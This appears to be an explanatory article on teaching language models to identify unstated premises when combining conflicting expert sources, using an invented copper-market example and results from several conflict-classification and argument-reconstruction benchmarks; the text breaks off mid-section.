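# Training language models to surface hidden premises when synthesizing conflicting expert sources

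## What a hidden premise is and what a good synthesis does with it

A hidden premise is an unstated claim that an argument depends on. When two experts study the same market or disease and reach different conclusions, the cause is often a premise that one or both took for granted. Readers cannot see this from the conclusions alone, or from a summary that covers only what the experts wrote.

People now give much of this summarizing to large language models, AI systems that read and write text. When a model combines several experts' texts into one account, called a synthesis, it can blend their conclusions, adopt one, list them all, or identify the unstated claims that produce the disagreement. Identifying those claims takes some ideas from logic and a few from machine learning.

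### Arguments with parts left out

In logic, an argument is a set of statements in which some, the premises, support another, the conclusion. *Argument and Argumentation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives a similar definition. True premises guarantee a true conclusion in some arguments, but in others, including nearly all expert forecasts, they only make it more likely.

An enthymeme is an argument that leaves at least one premise or the conclusion unstated. Hitchcock, in *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, takes the standard example from Aristotle. To show that Doreius won a contest whose prize is a crown, a speaker need only say that Doreius won at the Olympics. The speaker can skip the premise that the Olympics award a crown because the audience already knows it.

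Most real arguments have gaps. When Hitchcock sampled arguments from scholarly books and from calls to radio talk shows, the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in only 6% of the scholarly arguments and 7.7% of the spoken ones. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) ran 3,175 arguments through a system that rewrites each one as a full list of premises and a conclusion. On average, about 41% of the listed premises were implicit. That figure is rough, because a language model decided which premises counted as implicit, and models had also written more than half of the arguments.

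Rewriting an argument in this way is called argument reconstruction, and it is mainly useful because it lets a reader check each premise separately. A reconstruction is faithful if it keeps the author's meaning and adds nothing the argument does not need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* gives an example from a New Hampshire newspaper. A coordinator for the Humane Society, an animal welfare group, supported a prison sentence for an organizer of dog fights, arguing that the minor penalties usual for misdemeanors would not deter enough. The reconstruction adds the premises that penalties for crimes should deter and that prison would deter better. Someone who thinks punishment exists to repay a wrong would reject the first premise, while someone who accepts it might still doubt that prison deters anybody.

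Writers leave premises out for several reasons. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, note that stating what the audience already accepts only slows the argument down, and that speakers prefer not to state grounds that might look weak. In a study of Italian campaign slogans that they cite, voters mostly let doubtful claims pass when a slogan only implied them, but objected at once when a pilot version stated them outright. Expert analysts probably omit premises for a more ordinary reason. As Govier points out in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, people are sometimes unaware of their own assumptions.

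### Two forecasts for copper

Take an invented example. Two analysts write about next year's copper market, where a deficit means that the world uses more copper than it produces. Analyst A writes:

> Copper will probably be in deficit next year. I put the chance at about 70%, because spending on power grids is rising.

Analyst B disagrees:

> I put the chance of a copper deficit next year at about 31%, because three new mines open in spring.

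The stated reasons do not conflict. Grid spending can rise in the same year that three mines open, and both analysts may well accept both facts. They differ over when the mines will start to produce. Neither says so, but A assumes the mines will open too late to add much to the year's supply, and B assumes they will open on time. B's assumption is easy to miss because "open in spring" reads like a fact, though it is a forecast until spring comes.

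A never mentions mines, so some test has to show that A's argument needs this premise. In *Necessary Assumptions*, Plumer proposes supposing that the candidate premise is false and asking whether the rest of the argument would still give good grounds for the conclusion. If it would, the argument does not need the candidate. Plumer tries this on a question from the US law school admission test. The passage says that a railroad with both commuter and freight customers serves neither group well, and concludes that a railroad must choose one market to succeed as a business. The unstated premise is that a railroad will not succeed unless it serves its customers well. If that were false, poor service would be no reason to expect failure, and the argument would no longer support its conclusion.

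The same test works on A. If the three mines opened on time and were large enough to make a deficit unlikely, rising grid spending would no longer support a figure of 70%. A's argument therefore depends on the mines being late.

Some premises would be enough to make an argument valid, but the argument does not need them. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 6,138 reasoning questions mostly from graduate admission exams, distinguishes necessary assumptions, which must be true for the argument to work, from sufficient assumptions, which would make it logically valid if added. In the railroad case, "no business succeeds unless it serves its customers well" would be sufficient, but the passage is only about railroads, and Plumer sees nothing in it that justifies attributing the wider claim to its author. For A, "no new mine anywhere will open next year" would also be sufficient,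 but A need not believe anything so sweeping, and a synthesis that attributed it to A would make the forecast look much weaker than it is.

Plumer was answering Stephen Norris and Robert Ennis, who held that no significant assumption is ever logically necessary. The copper case shows why someone might think so, since a strike at existing mines could also cause a deficit, and perhaps A had a strike in mind. Plumer replied that in the railroad example, every other premise that would close the gap implies the needed one, apart from a few trivial candidates. In the copper case, all the candidates share the claim that new supply will not keep up with new demand. If nobody disputes how much the three mines can produce, and A gives no hint of a strike, that claim amounts to saying that the mines will open late.

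One trivial candidate is always available. In A's case, it is "If spending on power grids is rising, then the chance of a copper deficit is about 70%," which closes the gap in the argument completely. Govier rules such statements out as missing premises because they only restate the step from premise to conclusion, and anyone able to judge the restatement could have judged the original argument directly.

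A presupposition differs from a hidden premise because it belongs to the wording of a single statement. Plumer (2016), in *Presumptions, Assumptions, and Presuppositions of Ordinary Arguments*, uses the argument that capital punishment should be the punishment for serious crimes because serious crimes should receive the most severe punishment possible. This argument presupposes that there are serious crimes, since otherwise one of its terms would refer to nothing. Its hidden premise, which the step from the reason to the conclusion depends on, is that capital punishment is the most severe punishment possible. B's sentence likewise presupposes that there are three new mines. Both analysts accept that, so mentioning it would not help explain why they disagree. Govier lists other things an argument can rest on, such as the topic being of interest to someone or the words keeping their usual meanings,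 and does not count these as missing premises either.

The author's motive is also separate from the hidden premise. A might work for a fund that profits when copper prices rise. That could explain why A wrote the forecast, but it has no bearing on whether grid spending makes a deficit likely. A may never have thought about the mines. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 22 machine learning practitioners, notes that a person may need an assumption they haven't used, or use one they don't need. To find a hidden premise, a reader has to study the argument, and doesn't need to know what the author thought or wanted.

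### How far a reader can trust a reconstruction

Recovering a hidden premise requires interpretation, and careful people disagree about the results. Pastor and Oostdijk had at least three annotators label each of 1,482 tweets on immigration and Covid-19 for enthymemes. With two possible labels, agreement was 0.516, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Analysts' reports may be easier to label because tweets are short and give little context, but two readers are still unlikely to produce identical lists.

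Critics may also be tempted to improve an argument while reconstructing it. Govier accepts that critics should be fair, but warns that a critic who is too generous ends up with a clear and cogent argument that the author never made.

Hitchcock goes further and doubts that a premise is usually missing at all. People who reason in this way have no sense of having left anything out, even when they reason privately, with no audience to fill the gap. On Hitchcock's account, they are following a rule of inference, and the supposed premise is only that rule written out as a statement. Hitchcock does allow for implicit premises, but only ones that are facts about the situation. For example, two travellers looking for Detroit airport decide to turn right because a sign to the right reads "Chicago", which makes sense only given which highway they are on and which one they want. The opening date of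 the mines is also such a fact, so the copper example still holds. But the objection does affect how to word the result. "A's forecast depends on the mines being late" is better than "A believes that the mines will be late", because the argument supports a claim about what the forecast depends on, not one about A's mind.

### Four syntheses of the same pair

A model with both copper forecasts in front of it might write this:

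> Analysts see roughly even odds, about 50%, of a copper deficit next year, as new mines offset higher spending on power grids.

This is averaging, where the synthesis reports a middle position that blurs the disagreement. An estimate of 50% may be reasonable for someone who has to bet on a single number, but neither analyst holds that view. It also fits neither scenario, since a deficit is likely if the mines are late and unlikely if they are on time.

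The model could instead take a side:

> Copper will probably run short next year. Spending on power grids is rising, and the chance of a deficit is about 70%.

Here the model has adopted A's conclusion without showing what it rests on or why it is better supported than B's. A reader would not even learn that there are new mines. A more cautious model might hedge:

> Experts disagree about whether there will be a copper deficit next year. One puts the chance at about 70%, citing power grids, and another at about 31%, citing new mines. The outlook remains uncertain.

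Every sentence in that version is accurate, yet it gives no account of why the analysts differ. A reader would probably guess that they disagree about how much copper the grids will need, which is wrong. The remaining option is to name the premise:

> Whether copper runs short next year depends largely on when three new mines open. Analyst A's forecast of about 70% depends on the mines opening late, while Analyst B's forecast of about 31% depends on them opening in spring, as planned. Neither analyst gives evidence about the schedule.

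A reader of this version can check mining companies' news about construction and permits to see whether the three mines are on schedule, and lean towards A or B accordingly. A cable manufacturer who deals with one of the mines may already know. The reader can also ask the analysts specific questions, such as what A's figure would be if the mines opened on time. Once spring comes, it will be clear which forecast relied on the wrong opening date. A reader given only the average can't tell what news should change it, and a reader given the hedged version has to choose between two numbers by reputation or taste. People who study disagreement call a premise like the opening date a crux, meaning that the sources differ on it and that its truth or falsity would change a conclusion.

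A writer who names the premise need not stay neutral. If two of the three mines had already announced long delays, a good synthesis would report the delays and conclude that a deficit had become more likely. Withholding that conclusion would be another form of hedging. Reporting the delays lets the reader see and check the reason for the conclusion, which simply taking sides would not.

Some professions already ask for part of this. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets standards that require analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. Neither A nor B did this, so whoever writes the synthesis has to.

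### How a model learns, and the order of the work

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Developers can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of worked examples, as Ryu and colleagues did with about 2,900 arguments and their reconstructions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, and a person, a program or another language model (an LLM judge) scores them. The training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly.

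The whole task, from the experts' texts to a trained model, runs in this order:

1. Classify the disagreement, since experts can also differ over values or over what a word means.
2. Reconstruct each source's argument and list the premises it needs but does not state.
3. Compare the lists and find the premises that divide the sources.
4. Write the synthesis around those premises.
5. Test whether they are the right ones.
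6. Train a model to do this for sources it has not seen before.

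## Telling what kind of disagreement the sources have

Two sources can contradict each other for reasons other than a hidden premise. Suppose Analyst B had written the copper forecast in January, and one of the mining companies announced a year's delay in March. B's 31% would be out of date, and a good synthesis would point that out and use the newer information. Or suppose A had forecast the market for refined copper and B the market for the ore concentrate that smelters buy. Both could be right, since one market can run short while the other has a surplus. In either case, a model that looked for a dividing premise would waste effort and might present readers with one it had made up.

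In the original example, both analysts wrote about the same market at the same time but assumed different opening dates for new mines, so the model should look for hidden premises. It should also look for them when experts weigh the same evidence differently. If both analysts knew that new mines usually open late, A might rely on that record while B trusted the companies' published schedules. Each forecast would then depend on an unstated view about which evidence deserves more weight.

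An apparent conflict between studies done under different conditions may or may not involve a hidden premise. If one trial finds that a drug works in adults and another finds that it fails in children, the trials don't disagree, and the synthesis only has to name the age groups. But an author who concludes from the adult trial that the drug simply "works" relies on the hidden premise that the result carries over to children.

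### What the published classifications distinguish

The broadest classification covers web searches. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, collected 458 search queries with about nine Google results each, and had expert annotators decide how the results for each query related to one another. The annotators chose among five types, each with a rule for how a model should answer:

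- No conflict: the model should answer directly.
- Complementary information: the sources give different answers that can all be true. Whether public transport is faster than driving, for example, depends on the city. The model should combine the answers.
- Conflicting opinions or research outcomes: the answers are incompatible, and the model should report the debate neutrally.
- Outdated information: the model should prefer the most recent source.
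- Misinformation: the model should ignore the source that is wrong.

To tell complementary answers from conflicting ones, annotators asked whether one person could reasonably agree with all of them. Deciding this often requires reading more than a search snippet. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave the seemingly contradictory dates 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles show that these refer to different events in the company's history.

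*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines four evidence states. Findings are compatible if they agree or complement each other. A conflict is apparent if the findings look opposed but the reported study conditions explain the difference, and substantive if nothing in the abstracts reconciles them. Evidence is insufficient if the abstracts do not establish the relationship in question. In one apparent conflict, oxidized LDL cholesterol increased the release of a protein in muscle cells from human arteries, while a study of a type of white blood cell suggested the opposite effect. In one substantive conflict, some rat studies found that the heart hormone ANP stimulates the release of renin, an enzyme that helps control blood pressure, and others found that it inhibits it.

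Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues (2026), in *BioDivergence*, also try to record what explains a divergence. They sort pairs of biomedical claims into six classes and add 13 "axes" along which studies can differ: population, geography, time period, measurement protocol, study design, dosage, disease subtype, organism strain, molecular background, clinical setting, sample source, definition of the outcome, and an unknown factor. In their opening example, one claim is that a cutoff of 2 mg/L for the antibiotic colistin correctly identifies susceptible bacteria in Greek intensive care units, and the other is that the same cutoff misclassifies 30% of resistant samples in a Thai study. Geography, bacterial strain and test method explain the difference, so this is a contextual contradiction rather than a direct one, which requires claims that remain incompatible under matched conditions.

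The three classifications line up roughly as follows.

| Why the sources differ | Cattan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues | Search for hidden premises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They studied different conditions | Complementary information | Apparent conflict | Contextual contradiction | Only if a source applies its finding beyond those conditions |
| One is outdated | Outdated information | No separate class | Contextual contradiction, on the time axis | No |
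| One is wrong | Misinformation | No separate class | No separate class | No |
| They rest on different assumptions, or weigh the evidence differently | Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Substantive conflict | Direct contradiction, or unresolved scientific controversy | Yes |
| They say too little to tell | No separate class | Insufficient evidence | Underspecified apparent contradiction, or evidence insufficiency | Not until the missing details turn up |

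None of them has a class for sources that rest on different assumptions. Those cases fall into a broad catch-all class, along with disputes over values and plain contradictions between experiments. Classifying the disagreement can therefore show that a search for hidden premises is unnecessary, but it can't show that a hidden premise exists.

Coarser schemes can do harm. *ConflictRAG* (2026) classes conflicts as factual, temporal or opinion. For factual conflicts, it ranks the sources on criteria such as authority, recency and specificity. For opinions, it presents every viewpoint with its source. If it classed the copper forecasts as a factual conflict, it would take sides by favouring whichever analyst ranked higher. If it classed them as opinions, it would hedge by listing both. In either case, the reader would not learn about the opening dates.

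Sources can also disagree because they measure or estimate something differently, which deserves a separate check because it is easy to miss. Two agencies that count unemployed people differently will publish different rates for the same month, and a synthesis should name the counting rules. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) separates these measurement conflicts from conflicts over scope or definition, changes over time, and directly opposed reports. Averaged over 32 models, complete recall of the conflicting claims was 38.9% for measurement conflicts but only about 18% for changes over time and for opposed reports.

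### How well models recognize the type

Cattan and colleagues gave five models the search results and definitions of the conflict types. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the same type as the annotators for 65.3% of queries. Always guessing "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

In a larger test, Zhang and colleagues drew 5,000 questions from 88,617 that an AI agent had labelled, and had two expert reviewers check them. They kept the questions that both reviewers approved on every criterion, then used a filter based on a language model to reduce these to 3,602, with about four abstracts each. Eight models classified between 50% and 79% of these questions correctly. On average, the models recognized 80.5% of compatible findings but only about half of the conflicts. They tended to underestimate how serious a conflict was, mistaking 29.7% of apparent conflicts for compatible findings and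 34.9% of substantive conflicts for apparent ones.

The second error matters more here because a model that attributes the disagreement to a difference between the studies, such as dose or cell type, has no reason to look for a hidden premise. Its synthesis will also sound well informed, because studies nearly always differ in some such detail. Zhang and colleagues guard against this error by specifying in their definition that a difference in method does not by itself explain a conflict.

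The results from Hossain and colleagues are harder to interpret because their labels are weak. They used a small language model, Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters, to label the test pairs, and they report no comparison with expert labels. As a check, they had another small model, Llama 3.1, relabel about 1,000 pairs. The two models agreed on 64% of them, for a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of only 0.20. Llama also found 66 direct contradictions in a sample where Qwen had found one. Llama saw only the claims, while Qwen had also seen the abstracts, so the low agreement doesn't show that Qwen was wrong, but it does show that the labels depend heavily on which model assigns them and what it reads.

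Direct contradictions and unresolved controversies are the classes that would call for a search for hidden premises, but they made up only 31 of 2,500 pairs in an early version of the BioDivergence test set, and the corrected version has none. BioDivergence can therefore test whether a model notices that different conditions explain a divergence, but not whether it recognizes a disagreement that conditions don't explain.

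The correction dealt with articles that appeared in both the training and the test data. One abstract can yield many pairs of claims, and in the early version 93.6% of test pairs shared an article with the training set, so a model could have done well by memorizing articles. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt the sets with no article in common, and their trained model's F1 score on contextual contradictions fell from 0.521 to 0.401, a drop they attribute to the earlier overlap. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the true cases with fewer false alarms.)

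Memory of the training articles may account for little of the 12-point drop. In their own tables, Mistral 7B, which they never trained on any of these articles, fell by almost as much between the same two test sets, from 0.502 to 0.389. The new test set is probably just harder, perhaps because contextual contradictions make up a smaller share of it. It is still right to keep training and test articles separate.

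The axes were harder to predict than the classes. On the early test set, the trained model correctly identified the main reason for a divergence in 56.1% of cases, compared with 55.2% for always guessing the most common reason.

### Whether this step needs a language model

A decision model can choose one of the five labels without writing text. It reads the same material as a model that writes text but returns only a probability for each permitted answer, which makes it faster and cheaper. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, ran 11 such models on 406 of the queries from Cattan and colleagues.

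The decision models classified 50.0% to 67.0% of the queries correctly, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70.0% for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. Decision models cost at most 41 cents per thousand queries, against $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Khatri and colleagues also tested sending Gemini 3.8 Flash only the quarter of queries on which a decision model was least confident. Eight of the 11 combinations did about as well as Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, at 25% to 37% of its cost. On conflicting opinions, the type of disagreement most likely to involve hidden premises, four of the decision models on their own scored higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

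Accuracy fell for all 11 models when Khatri and colleagues split the decision into a series of yes-or-no questions (do the sources differ, could they all be right, is the topic contested, has the answer changed?). They traced part of the problem in one model, which was almost as likely to answer that all the sources could be right when the topic was contested as when the answers were compatible. Reordering the questions recovered some of the lost accuracy, but no model did significantly better than with a single question. Someone building this step should give the model all the definitions together and ask for one choice.

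Shuffling the sources also changed the chosen type of disagreement for 5.4% to 42.1% of queries, depending on the decision model, and for 9.4% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Running the classification again with the sources in another order takes little extra compute and can catch unstable answers.

Every system had trouble detecting false sources. In 96 queries without a conflict, the researchers rewrote one result to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of these queries as misinformation. The decision models ranged from 7.3% to 66.7%, and the two that caught the most also wrongly flagged about a fifth of the unaltered queries. With either kind of model, a synthesis could therefore present a false source as one side of an honest dispute.

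So a decision model is good enough to sort search results into these five types, but Khatri and colleagues did not test the finer distinction between apparent and substantive conflicts. Because a decision model writes no explanation, a language model still has to read the sources to reconstruct their arguments.

### What the type does for the answer

Knowing the type of disagreement can greatly change an answer. Cattan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, answer the queries under several conditions, and an LLM judge decided whether each answer followed the rule for its type. On conflicting opinions, 36.2% of answers followed the rule when the model had only the query and the sources. The figure rose to 73.3% when the model first classified the conflict in a separate step, and to 87.9% when the researchers supplied the true type. A manual review of some of the failures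 found answers that gave only one viewpoint or heavily favoured one.

Khatri and colleagues repeated the experiment and found a much smaller effect. With reasoning mode off, 82.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers on conflicting opinions followed the rule when the model wasn't given the type of disagreement, and 97.1% did when it was given the correct type. Their judge was more lenient overall, which left less room for improvement. Under a second judge, giving the correct type also improved results across all types, but giving the type Gemini 2.5 Flash had predicted did not. Correct classifications helped in both studies, but the benefit of a model's own imperfect classifications depends on the judge.

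Neither study measured whether an answer explained the disagreement. The rule for conflicting opinions requires a neutral summary, which can be pure hedging, so an answer could score perfectly without mentioning a hidden premise. For example, one passing answer to a question about where the hot dog originated stated that historians debate the matter and that Frankfurt and Vienna both claim the sausage, but it did not say what the historians disagree about.

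Zhang and colleagues set the opposite rule for substantive conflicts. A model has to commit to one main conclusion, justify it from the abstracts, and report opposing findings as limitations. Even when the prompt included the true conflict type and this rule, the models' conclusions matched the reviewers' reference answer in only 4.10% to 33.85% of cases. Adding these to the prompt raised the share of answers that followed the rule by 10 percentage points, but raised agreement with the reference answer by less than one point.

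An automated diagnosis of 5,376 failed answers found that in 69.16% of them the model did not choose a main conclusion, although the prompt told it to. In only 1.49% did the model misread the evidence. The test conditions may partly explain the failure to choose, since several models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, ran with reasoning switched off, and Gemini 3.6 Flash ran with it set to the minimum.

These figures don't show that models should always commit. Zhang and colleagues kept a substantive conflict only if the reviewers found one conclusion clearly better supported, for instance because it came from a randomized trial and the other from preliminary work. Declining to choose is an error in that set by design. It would be correct where the evidence is evenly balanced, and the benchmark leaves those conflicts out. (When a synthesis should commit is a question about how to write it.)

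### Different conclusions from the same evidence

The stronger models in that study failed in a way more relevant to hidden premises. When Gemini 3.6 Flash missed the reference answer, it had usually chosen a conclusion, and in 41.86% of its failures it chose one that an abstract supported but the reviewers had not preferred. For one question, the reference answer was that a gene variant increases the risk of colorectal cancer. Gemini concluded that the variant reduces the risk, citing a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies.

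An expert could defend either choice. Preferring the meta-analysis assumes that pooled results deserve more weight than whatever favours the other answer. If the synthesis states this assumption, readers can accept or reject it. Grading the answer as right or wrong against the reference doesn't measure whether the synthesis stated the assumption.

Experts can also reach different results from the same data, because an analysis involves many small choices and published papers seldom report them all. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, looked for such choices in 20 published studies based on SEER, a large US cancer registry. An AI agent first tried to reproduce each study from the registry data and succeeded for 77.4% of 2,190 claims. Of the 420 claims it could not reproduce, 47 failed because the paper and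 its documentation did not specify which analysis the authors had run.

For each finding it reproduced in full, the system listed the analytical choices, such as which patients to include or which statistical model to use. It then replaced one choice at a time with a defensible alternative and reran the analysis. This is much like Plumer's test for a needed premise, except that a computer recalculates the conclusion instead of a person imagining what would follow.

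The system flagged 55 of 579 findings (9.5%) as ones that a different analytical choice might seriously change. Experts examined ten of the flagged findings and judged that nine did not change consequentially under a defensible alternative. The tenth needed further review. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that most of the flags were false positives and that these cancer findings rarely depend on one unstated choice. Changing choices one at a time would miss any that matter only in combination. These results support rerunning the analysis, where the data are available, before attributing a disagreement between sources to an analytical choice.

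### Deciding which findings to compare

Every classification so far assumes that someone can tell whether two findings concern the same thing. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, tested this judgement with an artificial puzzle. Twelve laboratories run 22 experiments, with two laboratories reporting on each. In some laboratories' records, every sign has been flipped by accident, so increases appear as decreases. If two laboratories report the same direction for a shared experiment, then either both sets of records are flipped or neither is. The model must work out which laboratories' records are flipped. One solution fits 23 of the 24 clues, and a rival fits 22.

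GPT-5.6 Sol found the best solution in 90% of 48 puzzles when the clues were bare logical statements, and Claude Opus 5 found it in 96%. The researchers then rewrote the same clues as scientific reports, in which a rival solution better matched what a biologist would expect. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell to 65% and Claude's to 27%, and Claude usually chose the rival. Claude's score rose to 79% when the reports no longer favoured the rival.

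Claude also improved when the prompt explained how the reports related to one another. It scored 44% when told to put the evidence into formal terms before answering, and 92% when one more sentence explained that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the high eighties with either prompt. Zeevi and colleagues saw only final answers and do not claim that the best logical fit is always the best science. Still, a model's expectations about a subject can affect how it interprets a disagreement, and stating which findings belong together can counteract this.

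Listing each study's conditions may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues had one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, fill in a table of species, tissue, dose, timing and outcome for every abstract before answering. The model generated 2.4 times as much text as it did with only the answering rules, and its answers were no better. In the table instructions, they told the model not to reconcile the sources, so it recorded conditions without deciding which findings were comparable. That may be why the table didn't help, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

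A formal language can make explicit what kind of disagreement the sources have. He and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Natural Language*, present LARA, in which an author writes out claims, evidence and objections for a program to check. In one case study, they encode findings about methods for pruning neural networks (removing parts to make them smaller). Each claim names the systems compared, the measure used and the experimental setting. The rules treat "better" and "not better" as conflicting only when all three match. In that case, the arguments for the two claims attack each other, and the program marks both claims as contested. If only the setting differs, neither argument attacks the other and both claims stand.

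Unlike a language model's verdict, the program's result is always the same for the same encoding, and a reader can see which entry produced it. But He and Liu encoded the claims by hand, and the program can't check whether an encoding matches the original prose. It also doesn't compare claims if their settings differ at all. If A's "next year" ran from January and B's from April, the program would find no conflict between the copper forecasts, although a three-month shift hardly explains the gap between 70% and 31%. Someone who knows the market has to decide which differences matter.

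With the dates aligned, the program would only mark both forecasts as contested, because neither encoded argument includes a start date for mine production.

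## Recovering the unstated premises of a single source

Analyst A's copper forecast doesn't include a start date for the new mines, so a model has to infer from the argument that the forecast depends on one. It is safer to do this for one source at a time, because a model that reads both forecasts together can easily attribute to A the opposite of B's assumption, whether or not A's argument needs it.

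### Five steps, worked on Analyst A

Applied to A's copper forecast, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Isolate the conclusion. Here it is that the chance of a copper deficit next year is about 70%. The figure and the year should stay in, because "copper will run short" is a stronger claim and would need stronger premises.
2. List the stated reasons. A gives only one, that spending on power grids is rising.
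3. Find the gap. The reason is about money spent on grids, while the conclusion is about whether the world will use more copper than it produces. A doesn't mention production, or how much copper the grids will take.
4. Propose premises that would close the gap. It helps to write down more than are likely to survive.
5. Discard the premises that A need not hold. Plumer's test does most of this work: suppose that a candidate is false, and ask whether the stated reason would still support the conclusion.

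The last two steps might go like this for A:

| Candidate premise | If it were false | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| If grid spending rises, a deficit is about 70% likely | The forecast would lose its support | Discard, because it only restates the argument |
| Higher grid spending will raise copper use next year | Grid spending would have no bearing on next year's market | Keep |
| Copper use elsewhere will not fall by as much | Total use would not rise | Keep |
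| The market does not start with a large surplus | The extra use would only shrink the surplus | Keep |
| The new mines will not cover the added demand | Production would keep up with use | Keep |
| Warehouses hold little copper | Nothing would change, since a deficit compares use with production | Discard |
| Grid spending will rise for ten years | Next year's forecast would stand | Discard |

The first candidate passes Plumer's test, but it is the kind of restatement that Govier rules out, and it gives a doubtful reader nothing to look up. By contrast, "The new mines will not cover the added demand" could be false even if grid spending rises exactly as A expects, and a reader can check it against the mines' planned output and opening dates.

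It is unclear from A's text whether the mines would open late, or open on time and produce too little. A could also forecast 70% without being certain of any premise in the table, as long as A considered them likely.

### How people do this by hand

Intelligence analysts use a similar procedure called the key assumptions check. They write down a judgement, list the stated and unstated premises behind it, and ask why each one must be true and what could make it fail. They keep the premises that are necessary to the judgement. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends structured techniques like this to help analysts deal with incomplete and ambiguous information and the limits of the human mind.

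Analysts usually run the assumptions check on their own judgements, so they can say whether they hold an assumption. A model reading someone else's report has to infer the assumptions from the argument alone. Software can at least organize the work. *GroundWork* (2026) demonstrates one such tool with an analyst who asks whether the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years, and which assumptions support the answer. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for generating hypotheses, includes an assumptions check among its analytical skills for models. The model looks for implicit assumptions, stress-tests them, and builds alternative hypotheses on the fragile ones.

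Argumentation schemes help with the fourth step, proposing candidates. A scheme is a template for a common type of argument. An argument from expert opinion, for example, starts from the premises that a person is an expert in some field and asserts a claim in that field, and concludes that the claim is true. The philosopher Douglas Walton and colleagues catalogued about 60 schemes and attached critical questions to them. For expert opinion, the questions include whether the person is an expert in the right field, whether other experts agree, and whether the assertion rests on evidence. Someone who uses the scheme without addressing a question is usually assuming a favourable answer, and that answer is a candidate for the hidden premise.

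A's forecast is an argument from cause to effect, in which grid spending causes a deficit. One critical question for that scheme is whether anything else could interfere with the effect. New mines could prevent the deficit, so asking this question leads to the premise about supply.

Pastor and Oostdijk built their collection of political tweets around these schemes. In one tweet, the author argues that a vaccine's protection was unproven because Birx, who coordinated the White House's Covid-19 response, said so. The scheme for people in a position to know adds the missing premise that Birx is in a position to know about vaccines. A reader who rejects the argument can then say whether the problem is Birx's expertise or something else.

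Language models often leave out the premises an analysis depends on, even when the analysis is their own. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examined models setting up risk predictions for child welfare, healthcare and employment. The prompt told them to train only on untreated cases, which is sound only under certain assumptions. One is that treated and untreated people with the same records don't differ in some other way that affects the outcome. Among responses that implemented the procedure correctly, 2.4% from an initial set of models and 21.1% from a later set of frontier models named at least one such assumption. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 29 of 30 child-welfare responses, so models can do this, but someone building a synthesis system shouldn't count on it without an explicit step for naming assumptions.

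### The GAAR engine

The most complete automatic version of this step is GAAR (Generalized Automatic Argument Reconstruction), which Ryu and colleagues used to produce their 3,175 reconstructions. It improves on AAR, an engine designed for arguments in peer reviews of AI papers. AAR was built on the assumption that every argument is deductive, meaning that its premises, if true, guarantee its conclusion. It misrepresented 80.6% of inductive arguments, which generalize from examples, as deductive.

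GAAR works in six stages, which Ryu and colleagues illustrate with an argument for allowing abortion. Its author reasons that we allow contraception, that abortion likewise prevents a potential human being from developing, and that the morning-after pill makes the analogy even closer.

1. A language model looks for fallacies. It has to do this first because a formal fallacy, such as "if it snows, it is cold; it is cold; so it is snowing", is invalid by definition, and a faithful reconstruction should leave it invalid. In the abortion argument, the model detects a false equivalence, which is an informal fallacy and does not prevent a valid reconstruction.
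2. The model reconstructs the argument, with descriptions of different argument types to guide it. Its first attempt has six premises, two of them implicit. One is that preventing the development of a potential human being is the property that decides whether these practices are permissible. The other is that if two practices share this property and we allow one, we should allow the other.
3. The model translates every premise and the conclusion into formulas of first-order logic, which can express statements about all or some things of a kind.
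4. A solver, a program that reasons over formulas, checks whether the premises could all be true and the conclusion false. If they could, the reconstruction is invalid and returns to stage 2. If not, the solver prunes any premise that appears in no proof of the conclusion. Here it removes the premise about the morning-after pill.
5. The model translates the formulas back into English, so that the final list matches what the solver checked.
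6. An LLM judge applies three tests. Accuracy means that the premises and conclusion keep the author's meaning, completeness that no essential premise is missing, and parsimony that there are no unnecessary ones. If any test fails, the judge's comments go back to stage 2.

The solver does not check arguments with formal fallacies. A mistake in the first stage could keep the loop running forever, so GAAR can revise its verdict on fallacies after a set number of attempts.

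The judge rejected the first reconstruction of the abortion argument as inaccurate because its implicit premises were too general. They would also apply to celibacy, which the author had not meant to discuss. On the second attempt, the model restricted the premises to contraception and abortion, and the judge approved.

That revision is more faithful but less informative. The new implicit premises are that both practices prevent a potential human being from developing, and that if they are alike in this way and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion. This nearly repeats the argument. The first attempt at least included a principle that an opponent could dispute, namely that this one property settles the matter and the stage of development, for instance, is irrelevant.

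### How well GAAR performs

Ryu and colleagues compared GAAR with plain prompting, in which a model receives the same descriptions of argument types but has no solver or feedback. They ran GAAR on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning. An LLM judge compared two reconstructions of the same argument and chose the more faithful one.

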